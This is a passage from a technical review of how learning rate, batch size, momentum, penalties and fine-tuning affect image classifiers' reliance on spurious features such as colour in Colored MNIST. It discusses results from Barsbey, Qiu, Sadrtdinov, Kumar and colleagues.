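and the bias-dominant curve then follows from the two shares. With p = 0.859 and q = 0.3, for example, S_b is 20%. This is above the 14.1% that chance predicts, but only because all the filters that ended up bias-dominant must have come from the ones that already were.

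At the high learning rate, filters changed from bias-dominant to class-dominant and rarely the reverse. The high final share of class-dominant filters results from these changes, so subtracting it as a baseline removes part of the effect. Comparing against the baseline shows only whether a filter's early type helps predict its final type. It can't show whether class-dominant filters are inherently more stable or whether training at η = 0.1 pushes nearly all filters towards shape.

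These results come from one network at each learning rate, so they don't measure how much survival varies between runs. Most of Barsbey and colleagues' other results are averages over at least three runs. They call for further study of the phenomenon.

### Units that stay with the spurious feature

Qiu and colleagues found much more persistent spurious units in simpler tasks. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the core and spurious features are functions of separate parts of the list. In the parity task, the core feature is the product of ten numbers and the spurious feature is the product of four others. In the staircase task, each feature is the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, with 14 terms for the core feature and seven for the spurious one. A network can learn such a sum one term at a time, whereas it makes little progress on a product until it has found all the factors.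 The spurious feature predicts the label in 90% of examples, so ρ = 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units on fresh examples. They measured how well it had learned a feature by the correlation between that feature and the network's predictions on balanced data, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the parity task, the network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature much later. In the staircase task, it learned both at once, though at different speeds, so networks do not always go through a phase of using only the spurious feature.

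In both tasks, the units separated into two groups, as they did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. Almost all the units with large spurious weights late in training had concentrated on the spurious inputs throughout. The core feature developed in units whose spurious weights had not grown sharply at the start, and hardly any spurious units switched to it. A four-layer network trained on a staircase task showed the same separation. In its higher layers, core units received their input mainly from core units in the layer below.

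Qiu and colleagues also give a reason a spurious unit may be unable to change. If each of its spurious weights is larger than all its core weights combined, the core inputs no longer affect whether the unit fires. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the average gradient on its core weights is then zero, so average gradients cannot convert the unit however long training lasts.

This seems to contradict the survival test at η = 0.1, where many bias-dominant filters changed type. The learning rate may account for some of the difference. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0001 in these tasks, while Barsbey and colleagues used a high rate of 0.1 and a low rate of 0.001, and their filters seem to have changed type less at the low rate. But the two networks are so different that the same learning rate might not have the same effect in both. The inputs also differ, because core and spurious features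 occupy separate coordinates in the parity and staircase tasks, whereas colour and shape share the same pixels in Colored MNIST. A filter that detects red strokes may therefore need only small changes to detect strokes of any colour.

To test whether a network's units still encode the spurious feature, Qiu and colleagues replaced its last layer with a new one trained on balanced data to predict that feature. If the new layer succeeds, the feature is decodable from the units. At high correlations, the spurious feature stayed decodable long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. At ρ = 0.4, where the spurious feature matches the label only 60% of the time, it gradually became less decodable.

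They explain the difference with a network that is the sum of a core part and a spurious part. Let m_c be the amount that the core part adds to the margin on every example. The spurious part adds m_s to the margin on bias-aligned examples and subtracts it on bias-conflicting ones. With ψ as in the previous section, the average loss is

L = −(1 − ρ) ln ψ(m_c + m_s) − ρ ln ψ(m_c − m_s)

When m_c is 0, the best value of m_s is the balance margin, which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. Minimising the formula shows that the best m_s shrinks as the core part grows, but levels off at half the balance margin. For ρ = 0.1, it is 1.28 at m_c = 2 and 1.11 at m_c = 5. It stays positive because bias-aligned examples are more numerous, so some extra margin on them lowers the average loss. At m_c = 5, the margins are about 6.1 on bias-aligned examples and 3.9 on bias-conflicting ones, so the network classifies both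 kinds correctly, but its output still depends on the spurious feature. At ρ = 0.4, the balance margin is only 0.41, so training does little to preserve the spurious part.

### How colour can remain readable among class-dominant units

A network could lose most of its bias-dominant units and still encode colour, because dominance compares responses within one unit, while colour can be decoded from the whole layer. The unit in the worked example is class-dominant but still responds weakly to colour, with a BSI of 0.18, and many such responses can add up. Suppose that red shifts the output of each filter by 0.3 standard deviations. A classifier using one filter could then separate red images from an equal number of others with 56% accuracy. With 100 such filters, whose outputs otherwise vary independently, its accuracy would be 93%, even if all 100 were class-dominant.

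Some filters remained bias-dominant. If the final class-dominant share at η = 0.1 was 85.9%, there were about 72 of them out of 512, which may well be enough to identify a colour.

The last layer's weights determine whether the network uses what its units encode. Qiu and colleagues showed this by retraining only that layer, with a penalty on large weights, to predict the core feature. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious ones before retraining. After retraining on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01, so the ratio of core to spurious weights was 57. In the staircase task, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 17. Retraining on the original, biased data raised the ratio only to 3.6 in the parity task and 2.1 in the staircase task. Retraining did not change the hidden units or their selectivity, but the network relied far less on the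 spurious units afterward.

Qiu and colleagues used a similar method to look for separate groups of units in a larger image network, ResNet-50. They trained one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious feature, and counted the units with large weights in each. Few units appeared in both counts, and they concluded that the two features are largely disentangled in the last layer. But each count covers only a small part of the layer, so the overlap would be small by chance too. If the layer has the 2,048 units usual for a ResNet-50, two random selections of the same sizes would share almost as many:

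| Dataset | Units for the core feature | Units for the spurious feature | Units in both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Stacked images | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The stacked images resemble those of Shah and colleagues, with the photograph as the core feature. In all three cases, the observed overlap is slightly larger than chance predicts. This is compatible with units taking up the two features independently, and there is no sign that units with one feature avoid the other. Setting the shared units' weights to zero lowered the correlation with the core feature only slightly on Waterbirds, from 0.83 to 0.78, and made a negligible difference on the stacked images. The evidence for separate subnetworks is therefore much stronger in the parity and staircase tasks, where Qiu and colleagues could inspect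 the weights directly.

### Whether selective units matter

A more general objection to the survival test is that a unit's selectivity may have little to do with its importance to the network. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity during training. When they reduced selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, test accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried. They concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance, and advised caution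 in treating single units as representative of how a network works.

If a network can classify well with hardly any selective units, a rise in the number of class-dominant units doesn't by itself explain better accuracy. The same change in training could cause both. Similarly, average CSI doesn't by itself explain accuracy, however closely the two are correlated.

Selectivity may still matter at certain times and in certain layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked it in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass through the data. It then fell for three to five passes in the early and intermediate layers and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

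They then ablated units, setting their outputs to zero, and measured how far accuracy fell. In the early and intermediate layers, ablating the most selective units reduced accuracy more early in training than later, though this was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Even early in training, ablating the same number of random units reduced accuracy more than ablating the most selective ones. Class selectivity was therefore a poor guide to which units in these layers mattered most.

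Yet suppressing selectivity early in training harmed the network permanently. Networks penalized for selectivity from the start ended with clearly lower accuracy than networks with no penalty, while those penalized only from the fifth pass onwards did about as well. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early network is nearly linear, so later layers can use class information from earlier ones almost directly. They do not claim to know why this helps in the long run.

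In the last group of layers, however, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Barsbey and colleagues measured CSI and BSI in this same group, so the objection is weaker against the survival test than it would be in earlier layers. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet has no bias labels and Ranadive and colleagues report averages over many units. An average could stay steady while equal numbers of individual units gain and lose selectivity.

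Their ablations also test only class selectivity. A filter with a high BSI may have a large effect on the output, or almost none if its last-layer weights are very small. To find out, one could remove the bias-dominant filters at several points in training and compare the drop in unbiased accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random filters. If the bias-dominant filters had little effect on the output, their conversion at high learning rates could not explain much of the gain in accuracy.

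## What a higher learning rate does to reliance on spurious features

The two ResNet18 networks in the survival test come from a much larger set of runs in which Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate and kept the other settings fixed. On Colored MNIST, ResNet18's unbiased accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates, a difference of 23.2 points. Nam and colleagues' networks gained 15 points when the share of bias-conflicting images rose from 2% to 5%. Changing the learning rate can therefore matter more than having two and a half times as many bias-conflicting images, although the two groups trained different networks.

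### The sweeps

Most of the sweeps used four image datasets with a built-in spurious feature. Colored MNIST and Double MNIST both had ρ = 0.025. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the label is the object in a small photograph, and the spurious feature is how the image was corrupted. MNIST-CIFAR extends Shah and colleagues' stacked images to ten classes, with the photograph as the core feature and the digit as the spurious one. Corrupted CIFAR-10 and MNIST-CIFAR are harder, so Barsbey and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 for both.

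They trained each network with SGD at a constant learning rate, in batches of 100 and without any penalty on the weights, until it classified every training image correctly. They repeated this at higher and higher rates, and stopped when any run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest unbiased accuracy in each sweep, in per cent, generally averaged over at least three runs:

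| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1 | 69.3–72.5 | 35.2–35.4 | 46.9–51.9 |
| Small convolutional | 88.2–91.5 | 84.0–94.6 | 24.5–41.7 | 43.6–48.5 |
| ResNet18 | 68.3–91.5 | 85.4–95.6 | 26.2–47.5 | 35.2–47.8 |
| ResNet50 | 55.7–86.4 | 42.0–95.7 | 23.3–34.4 | 36.3–45.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.6–85.3 | 43.1–96.1 | 24.9–33.5 | 37.8–47.2 |

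These figures are minima and maxima, so they don't necessarily come from the smallest and largest learning rates in a sweep. The plotted curves show the direction of the effect, which Barsbey and colleagues summarise as larger rates giving greater robustness across datasets and architectures. They found the same in two artificial tasks with ρ = 0.1. On a version of Qiu and colleagues' parity task, a fully connected network's accuracy ranged from 55.3%, little better than guessing between two labels, to 85.7%. The other task is to tell moons from stars, and the spurious feature is the image quadrant containing the shape. Accuracy on that task ranged from 74.3% to 81.2%.

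Even at the best learning rate, networks still rely heavily on spurious features in the harder data. ResNet18 reached at most 47.5% accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR. For ordinary CIFAR-10, which has photographs without digits, the accuracy axis of Barsbey and colleagues' plot runs from 60% to 75%.

The ranges have no error bars, but a second sweep of ResNet18, run to compare learning rate with other training settings, gives some idea of the noise. Both sweeps started at η = 0.001. The lowest accuracy on Colored MNIST was 68.3% in the first sweep and 72.3% in the second, and on Double MNIST it was 85.4% and 88.1%. If the two sweeps otherwise used the same settings, averages can differ by three or four points by chance. The fully connected network gained about that much on each dataset, so those two gains may be noise. Gains of 20 points or more are well outside this range.

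### Whether low-rate networks only need more time

Training every network to 100% accuracy gives slower networks more steps, which partly guards against mistaking slow learning for lasting reliance on the spurious feature. In the parity task, for example, the plotted run at a low learning rate lasts about 15,000 steps and the one at a high rate about 3,500.

Barsbey and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on Colored MNIST for longer, until the training loss was below 0.00001 and the gradient was almost zero. At both low and high learning rates, test accuracy barely changed after the network first classified all training images correctly.

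The low-rate network is therefore not gradually learning digit shapes, because it has already fitted the red sevens in some other way, presumably by memorising them, and nothing in the training data pushes it further. This leaves finite steps and batch noise as the differences between real training and the idealised calculation that could explain the gap. The gap is probably permanent because the training set is small enough to memorise.

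### Network size

Barsbey and colleagues observe that the learning rate makes more difference in more expressive networks. On Colored MNIST, the range across learning rates is 3 points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. On Double MNIST, it is 3 points for the fully connected network and 54 for ResNet50.

The larger networks have a wider accuracy range because their lowest accuracy is much lower. All four convolutional networks reached between 94% and 97% on Double MNIST at their best learning rate. At their worst rate, the two smaller networks still reached about 85%, while the two larger ones fell to about 43%. If ResNet50 still classified nearly all bias-aligned test images correctly at its worst rate, its accuracy on the bias-conflicting ones was only about 36%. A high rate thus prevented a failure to which the large networks were more prone, but did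 not make them better than the small ones.

Memorisation would explain this. A network with many more weights than it needs can more easily memorise 1,500 exceptions without giving up the rule they contradict. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that low learning rates allow this memorisation, and cite earlier evidence that excess capacity strengthens reliance on spurious features. The fully connected network is probably insensitive to learning rate for another reason. Its best accuracy on Colored MNIST, 76.1%, is well below the small convolutional network's worst, 88.2%, so its design seems to limit how well it can learn shape at any learning rate.

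However, network size does not reliably predict the effect. Wide ResNet-101-2 is larger than ResNet50 but has a narrower range on Colored MNIST, and ResNet18 has the widest range on MNIST-CIFAR and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The choice of learning rates accounts for some of this, since a shorter sweep would yield a narrower range even if all three networks responded equally. On MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 was trained at rates from 0.001 to 0.25, a factor of 250, but the two larger networks were trained only at rates from 0.005 to 0.1, a factor of 20.

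The same caution applies to the one sweep that showed no effect. The fully connected network's accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR stayed within 0.1 points, but its learning rates ran only from 0.001 to 0.01. This kind of network did poorly on the two harder datasets, so Barsbey and colleagues widened it and raised ρ to 0.25 for those datasets. Its results in those two columns are therefore not comparable with the rest.

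### When the high rate matters

A high learning rate seems to have most of its effect early in training. Barsbey and colleagues started training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 by a chosen step. When they lowered it by step 1,000, the network kept almost all the advantage of training at 0.1 throughout. With batches of 100, that is two passes through the 50,000 training images. CIFAR-10 has no labelled spurious feature, so this result concerns ordinary test accuracy.

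On Colored MNIST, higher starting learning rates still gave better results when each rate was divided by ten after step 1,000. This is weaker evidence about timing, because the networks that started at higher rates also finished at higher rates.

The first thousand steps may not be a special period after which the outcome is fixed. A thousand steps at 0.1 cover as much of the idealised path as 100,000 steps at 0.001, so the network may simply have done most of its learning by then. Separating these explanations requires training at a low rate first and raising it later. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) did this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*. After the network had settled at a low rate, a higher one could still improve its test accuracy considerably, though not much beyond what the higher rate achieved from the start. A high rate early on may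 therefore be sufficient but not necessary. Their data had no known spurious feature, so they did not test whether this also holds for reliance on one.

There is a further complication in networks with normalisation layers, such as the ResNets. These layers rescale their inputs, so multiplying all the weights w that feed such a layer by a constant c leaves the output unchanged. The gradient then shrinks by the factor c while the weights grow by it, and the change in the direction of w in one step is proportional to

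η / ‖w‖²

Sadrtdinov and colleagues call this kind of quantity the effective learning rate. It falls during training even if η is constant. Since a change in the length of w does not affect the loss, the gradient g is perpendicular to w, and under plain SGD without a weight penalty each step lengthens the weights:

‖w_(t+1)‖² = ‖w_t‖² + η²‖g_t‖²

If the length of the weights doubles, the effective rate drops to a quarter. The increase in length depends on η², so the effective rate tends to fall faster when the learning rate is high. Training at a constant rate of 0.1 therefore resembles a schedule that starts high and declines. To avoid this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues kept the length of the weights fixed in their main experiments.

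### How high the rate can go

With this control in place, Sadrtdinov and colleagues distinguish three ranges of learning rate. Below a convergence threshold, training at a constant rate fits the training data almost perfectly. Above it, the loss keeps fluctuating around a higher level. At still higher rates, the network does no better than guessing.

Below the threshold, test accuracy rose steadily with the learning rate. But accuracy was highest when training started slightly above the threshold and then either switched to a low rate or averaged the weights from several points in training. Starting well above the threshold lost this advantage, unless the rate was lowered gradually through the range just above it. The pattern was largely the same for a ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way, with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

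These results are compatible with Barsbey and colleagues' sweeps. A network that reaches 100% training accuracy at a constant rate is, roughly speaking, below the threshold or close to it, so most of their sweeps must lie in the range where both groups found that higher rates are better. Their stopping rule also excluded rates that ruined accuracy. Higher rates are therefore better only up to a limit, which depends on the network, the data and the schedule.

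Sadrtdinov and colleagues also studied which features networks used in an artificial task where each input contained 16 features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. They tested the trained networks on inputs in which only one feature carried information. Networks trained at low rates used all 16 about equally and learned none of them reliably. Those trained near the threshold relied much more on a few, and accuracy on ordinary test inputs was highest where this concentration was strongest. Networks trained at higher rates could not use any feature well.

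None of the 16 features was misleading, so concentrating on a few of them did no harm. When one feature is spurious, the harm depends on which features the network keeps. On Colored MNIST, a network that concentrates on the most reliable feature in training would keep shape. If both features were always right in training, as in Shah and colleagues' dataset with fifty coordinates, selecting features by their reliability would not favour the core feature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues caution that spurious features could complicate the relation between learning rate and generalisation.

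### An earlier explanation

The idea that a high learning rate can keep a network from using a shortcut predates these sweeps. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images that a network could use to memorise them. A network with a low initial rate learned to use the patch immediately, which hurt its accuracy on unmodified images, while one with a high initial rate did not use it until the rate was lowered.

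Their theory explains this by the order in which the network learns patterns. Suppose that 20% of the examples contain only pattern P, 20% only pattern Q, and 60% both. P is noisy, so learning it takes many examples, but a straight boundary can separate its classes. Q has almost no noise but needs a bent boundary, because each input lies close to one of three directions, and the middle direction has a different label from the outer two.

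At a low learning rate, a two-layer network learns Q first. The 60% of examples with both patterns then contribute little further gradient, which is another case of gradient starvation, so the network has to learn P from the 20% that contain only P. At a high rate, noise in the updates keeps the network from fitting Q's fine distinctions, and it learns P from all 80% of the examples that contain it. It learns Q after the rate drops. Li and colleagues prove this for SGD with added random noise and a penalty on large weights.

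The explanation does not carry over easily to Colored MNIST. In this theory, a high rate delays learning of the pattern that needs the more complex boundary, but colour is the simpler of the two features in Colored MNIST. The theory would, if anything, predict that a high-rate network learns colour first and shape later. Barsbey and colleagues do describe networks that rely on colour early in training at both high and low rates, but move away from it later only at high rates. The high rate therefore has to undo existing reliance, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment it prevented the reliance from forming. High rates can help against shortcuts in both cases, but the two findings probably need different explanations.

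### Ordinary image classification

High learning rates also improve accuracy on standard datasets without an added shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues propose that part of this improvement comes from reduced reliance on spurious features, because ordinary photographs contain some that are rare or hard to notice.

To look for these, they trained ten ResNet18 networks at a low learning rate and ten at a high one, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then selected the test images that at least eight of the high-rate networks and at most two of the low-rate networks classified correctly. They used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the outputs. The low-rate networks relied more on the background or the object's colour and texture, while the high-rate networks relied more on its outline.

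This comparison can illustrate a difference but cannot show how common it is, because the images were selected as ones on which low-rate networks fail and high-rate networks succeed, so we would expect the two to use somewhat different features. Barsbey and colleagues therefore added two numerical measures. The first is the entropy of the pixel contributions, which is higher when they are more spread out. The second is the background's share of the contributions, calculated after a segmentation program separated each image into object and background. By these measures, networks relied less on background and texture as the learning rate rose. ResNet18 networks trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet showed the same tendency.

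The link to spurious features is still indirect. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so a blue background that helps identify aeroplanes in the training images also does so in the test images. By the definition used so far, it is not spurious for the dataset as a whole. It is misleading only on particular images, such as a ship against the same blue. The change in attribution could also be a consequence of higher accuracy, if the network uses the background less because it has become better at recognising objects. A more direct test would be to replace the backgrounds of test images and measure the drop in accuracy at each learning rate.

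Sadrtdinov and colleagues provide some independent support with a different method. They split each CIFAR-10 test image into four components, from its constant background colour to its finest detail, and tested the networks on one component at a time. At low rates, the networks used all four about equally, with a slight preference for background colour and coarse structure. At rates just above the convergence threshold, they did much better on detail of medium fineness than on anything else, and earlier work associates this range of detail with robust image classification. In this experiment, a high rate therefore favoured more complex and more useful features, although it might have been expected to favour the easiest ones.

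The networks in Barsbey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plot reached only about 60% to 75% accuracy, whereas Sadrtdinov and colleagues reached about 95% with the same type of network and a more usual training procedure. An effect found in weakly trained networks may not persist in well-trained ones. Barsbey and colleagues partly address this concern by using a standard procedure on CIFAR-100. They trained with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), lowered the learning rate gradually and selected models on validation data. They report that their main findings still held.

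### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

All the sweeps in the table start from random weights. Many applications instead fine-tune a network pretrained on a large general dataset. Such a network may already contain useful core features, and large steps could damage them.

Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the celebrity faces of CelebA, using AdamW with learning rates between 0.0000001 and 0.0001. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% and was better at high rates. They report similar results for Waterbirds.

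The results at the low end of this sweep may reflect incomplete training rather than a stable preference for the spurious feature. AdamW changes each weight by roughly η per step at most, and CelebA has about 163,000 training images, or 10,200 batches of 16. At the lowest rate, a full pass through the data can move each weight by only about 0.001, including the randomly initialized weights of the new last layer. Even the highest rate in the sweep is one that others would consider ordinary for fine-tuning.

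Even the best result is low compared with what careful tuning can achieve. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 networks with ordinary SGD. They tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and also chose when to stop. Worst-group accuracy reached 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, about 39 and 26 points more than Sagawa and colleagues' standard networks. (Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as CelebA's core feature and hair colour as the spurious one, the reverse of the usual task. If that is not a slip, their CelebA figures are not comparable with these.)

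Before the later sweeps, Idrissi and colleagues found that the learning rate influenced robustness more than any other setting. But low rates worked best when they reweighted the data so that every group appeared equally often. This does not necessarily contradict the later sweeps. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that balancing groups in effect raises ρ, and in fully balanced data the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so a high rate may have little left to correct.

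Their results also show that the right settings are hard to find without knowing the spurious feature. They selected the best networks by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they selected by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, averaged over four benchmarks, fell 15.6 points from 73.5%.

### Whether fine-tuning contradicts the finding

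Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy on test data similar to the training data (85.1% against 82.9%), but a lower one on ten test sets that differed from the training data (59.3% against 66.2%).

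A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Its output is v·Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the last layer. For a single example with output error e, the gradient with respect to B is proportional to e times the outer product of v and x. Fine-tuning therefore changes B along directions that occur in the training inputs and leaves it unchanged in all others. Because v starts random, the early errors are large, and B changes a lot while v is still adapting. The final v fits the changed features, so the network does badly on inputs that depend on the unchanged ones.

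Kumar and colleagues prove this result in the limit of an infinitely small learning rate, so it doesn't require large steps. Their experiments also suggest that the learning rate is not the main cause. They tried choosing the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the test sets that differed from the training data, which would not be possible in practice. Fine-tuning still improved only to 61.3%, while linear probing reached 67.1%.

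Starting fine-tuning with a better last layer helped much more. Kumar and colleagues first trained that layer alone and then fine-tuned the whole network, which gave 68.9% accuracy on the differing test sets and 85.7% on the similar ones. On a dataset of animal photographs, this reduced the change in the features of the training classes from 0.0188 to 0.0011. The early errors were smaller, which made the updates smaller at the same learning rate.

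Kumar and colleagues' results do not conflict with Barsbey and colleagues'. Kumar and colleagues compare changing the pretrained features with leaving them fixed, and most of their test sets contain new kinds of input, such as brown bears after training on black bears, or photographs after training on sketches. Barsbey and colleagues' test images contain the same shapes and colours as the training images, in different combinations. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor (71% against 66% on the animal photographs). A network trained from random weights has no good features to protect at the start, so large changes carry less risk.

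Their results limit how far the sweeps apply. If a pretrained network already computes the core feature well, the best way to reduce reliance on the spurious one may be to change the features very little and retrain mainly the last layer. A high learning rate could then do harm for reasons that don't arise when training from scratch. Neither group tested this directly, which would mean increasing the learning rate from the same pretrained weights while tracking both a known spurious feature and the quality of the core one.

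Methods designed for robustness are a clearer exception. *Rank2Replace* (2026) compares several of them at matched learning rates and weight decay. One is Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which gives most weight to the group with the highest loss. Without weight decay, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased its worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.3%. With a weight decay of 0.1, the same increase reduced it from 58.2% to 49.3%.

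One possible reason is that weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. Raising the learning rate tenfold therefore also makes the shrinkage ten times stronger, so the experiment changes more than the size of the gradient steps. But the combined effect follows no simple rule. For invariant risk minimisation, another method in the comparison, adding the same weight decay at the higher learning rate raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5%.

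## Batch size, momentum, penalties and the choice of optimizer

Like weight decay, batch size, momentum and the choice of optimizer affect the size and direction of each weight update. Smaller batches and higher momentum act much like a higher learning rate, and on Colored MNIST they raise a ResNet18's accuracy almost as much. Adam and Muon change the update more because they largely ignore the gradient's size. This helps the network learn features with small gradients, whether core or spurious.

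### How far one image moves the weights

For a batch of B images, plain SGD moves the weights by η/B times the gradient of each image, where η is the learning rate. Halving the batch therefore increases one image's effect on a step as much as doubling the learning rate does. Over one pass through the data, batches of 100 at η = 0.1 and batches of 50 at η = 0.05 both use each image's gradient once, multiplied by 0.001. With the smaller batches, the gradients for half of every hundred images are computed after the weights have been updated on the other half. If the weights change little in between, both runs end with nearly the same weights.

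The same ratio sets the amount of noise. A batch gradient equals the gradient on the whole dataset plus a random deviation with variance C/B, where C is the variance for a single image. Each step thus adds η²C/B to the variance of the weights. Covering a stretch τ = ηt of the idealised path takes τ/η steps, which together add τ(η/B)C. Momentum repeats each push in later steps, reduced by a factor μ each time, so the push has 1 + μ + μ² + … = 1/(1 − μ) times its original effect. Replacing η by the effective learning rate η/(1 − μ) gives

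noise scale ≈ η / (B(1 − μ))

With a learning rate of η = 0.001, batches of 100 images and no momentum, the noise scale is 0.00001. Raising the learning rate to 0.01, cutting the batch size to 10 or setting the momentum to 0.9 would increase it tenfold.

This approximation assumes the gradient barely changes from one step to the next, so it fails when steps are large enough to overshoot. Suppose the gradient along some direction grows by h for every unit the weights move. Without momentum, averaged steps along that direction diverge once η exceeds 2/h, whatever the batch size. With momentum, the limit on η is 2(1 + μ)/h, which for μ = 0.9 allows an effective learning rate of up to 38/h. A run with high momentum can therefore be much further from diverging than a run with a high learning rate and the same noise scale.

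Individual updates can also differ at the same noise scale. With ρ = 0.025, about 93% of batches of three contain no bias-conflicting image and nearly all the others contain one, while a typical batch of 100 contains two or three. If η/B is the same, the gradient from each of these images is multiplied by the same factor, but the larger batch combines several of these gradients in one update, where they can add up to a larger change in the weights. If it takes a single large update to dislodge a spurious feature, a high learning rate should work better than small batches at the same noise scale.

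### Other settings on the same network

Barsbey and colleagues varied six other settings on ResNet18, one at a time. They changed the batch size, the momentum, and the strength of two penalties, L1, which grows with the absolute size of the weights, and L2, which grows with their squares. They also tried focal loss, which multiplies each image's cross-entropy loss by (1 − π_y)^γ, where π_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With γ = 2, an image with π_y = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, while a confidently misclassified image contributes almost all of it. Finally, they tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. This steers training towards weights where small changes in any direction keep the loss low.

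The table gives the highest unbiased accuracy (%) in each sweep. The last two columns give the highest prunability and average CSI on Colored MNIST. Prunability is the average share of its accuracy that a network keeps as it loses between 10% and 90% of its units.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Prunability | Average CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 96.4 | 47.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
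| Momentum | 91.2 | 95.7 | 46.4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 96.6 | 46.2 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 | 95.9 | 46.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7 | 97.1 | 47.1 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 95.9 | 40.4 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 91.0 | 95.8 | 34.1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| High learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3 | 97.8 | 48.3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The seven single settings give accuracies within 2.5 points of each other on Colored MNIST and within 1.4 points on Double MNIST, so any of them can provide most of the accuracy benefit of a high learning rate on these two datasets. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy is 7 points lower with focal loss than with a high learning rate, and 13 points lower with sharpness-aware training.

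Barsbey and colleagues list batch sizes from 0.01 to 0.3333. These are probably inverses of the number of images per batch, since the default batch is 100, so the batches would have ranged from 100 images down to three. The results fit this reading, because the lowest accuracy in the batch-size sweep on Colored MNIST was 68.4%, almost the same as the lowest accuracy in ResNet18's first learning-rate sweep, which was 68.3% with batches of 100.

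The momentum, focal-loss and sharpness-aware sweeps also start from 68% to 69%, so all four sweeps probably kept the learning rate at 0.001, the lowest value in the first learning-rate sweep. The two penalty sweeps and the second learning-rate sweep start from 72% to 73%. The sweeps fall into the same two groups on the other two datasets, so some unreported setting probably differed between the groups. If so, the four-point gap between the two learning-rate sweeps is not due only to chance, and the averages are less noisy than the gap made them seem.

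If the learning rate was 0.001, a batch size of three gives the same noise scale as a learning rate of 0.033 with batches of 100, and a momentum of 0.99 gives the same noise scale as a learning rate of 0.1. The learning-rate sweep on Colored MNIST went up to 0.15. The best accuracies follow the same order, at 90.3% for batch size, 91.2% for momentum and 92.2% for learning rate. But on Double MNIST, small batches did slightly better than high learning rates. The approximation therefore predicts the best accuracies to within a point or two, but this is a loose test because the highest accuracy in a sweep may not come from its most extreme setting.

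The sweeps differ more in their units than in their accuracy. On MNIST-CIFAR, the highest average CSI was 0.38 in the learning-rate sweep, 0.35 with momentum and 0.26 with small batches, although the three best accuracies were within 1.3 points of each other. The lower CSI with small batches may be due to that sweep's smaller noise scale, or the equivalence between the settings may not hold for what single units encode.

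### What the comparison says about learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues argue that high learning rates consistently combine accuracy, prunability and use of the core feature, and that they match or surpass the other settings in this. They do not claim that the learning rate always gives the highest accuracy. On all three datasets, the L1 penalty reached a higher maximum prunability and CSI than the learning rate did, but its maximum accuracy was 0.5 to 1.9 points lower. Each maximum is taken over a whole sweep, and a penalty strong enough to make a network very prunable may also reduce its accuracy. The maximums alone therefore do not establish the argument, which depends on how the three measures change together along each sweep.

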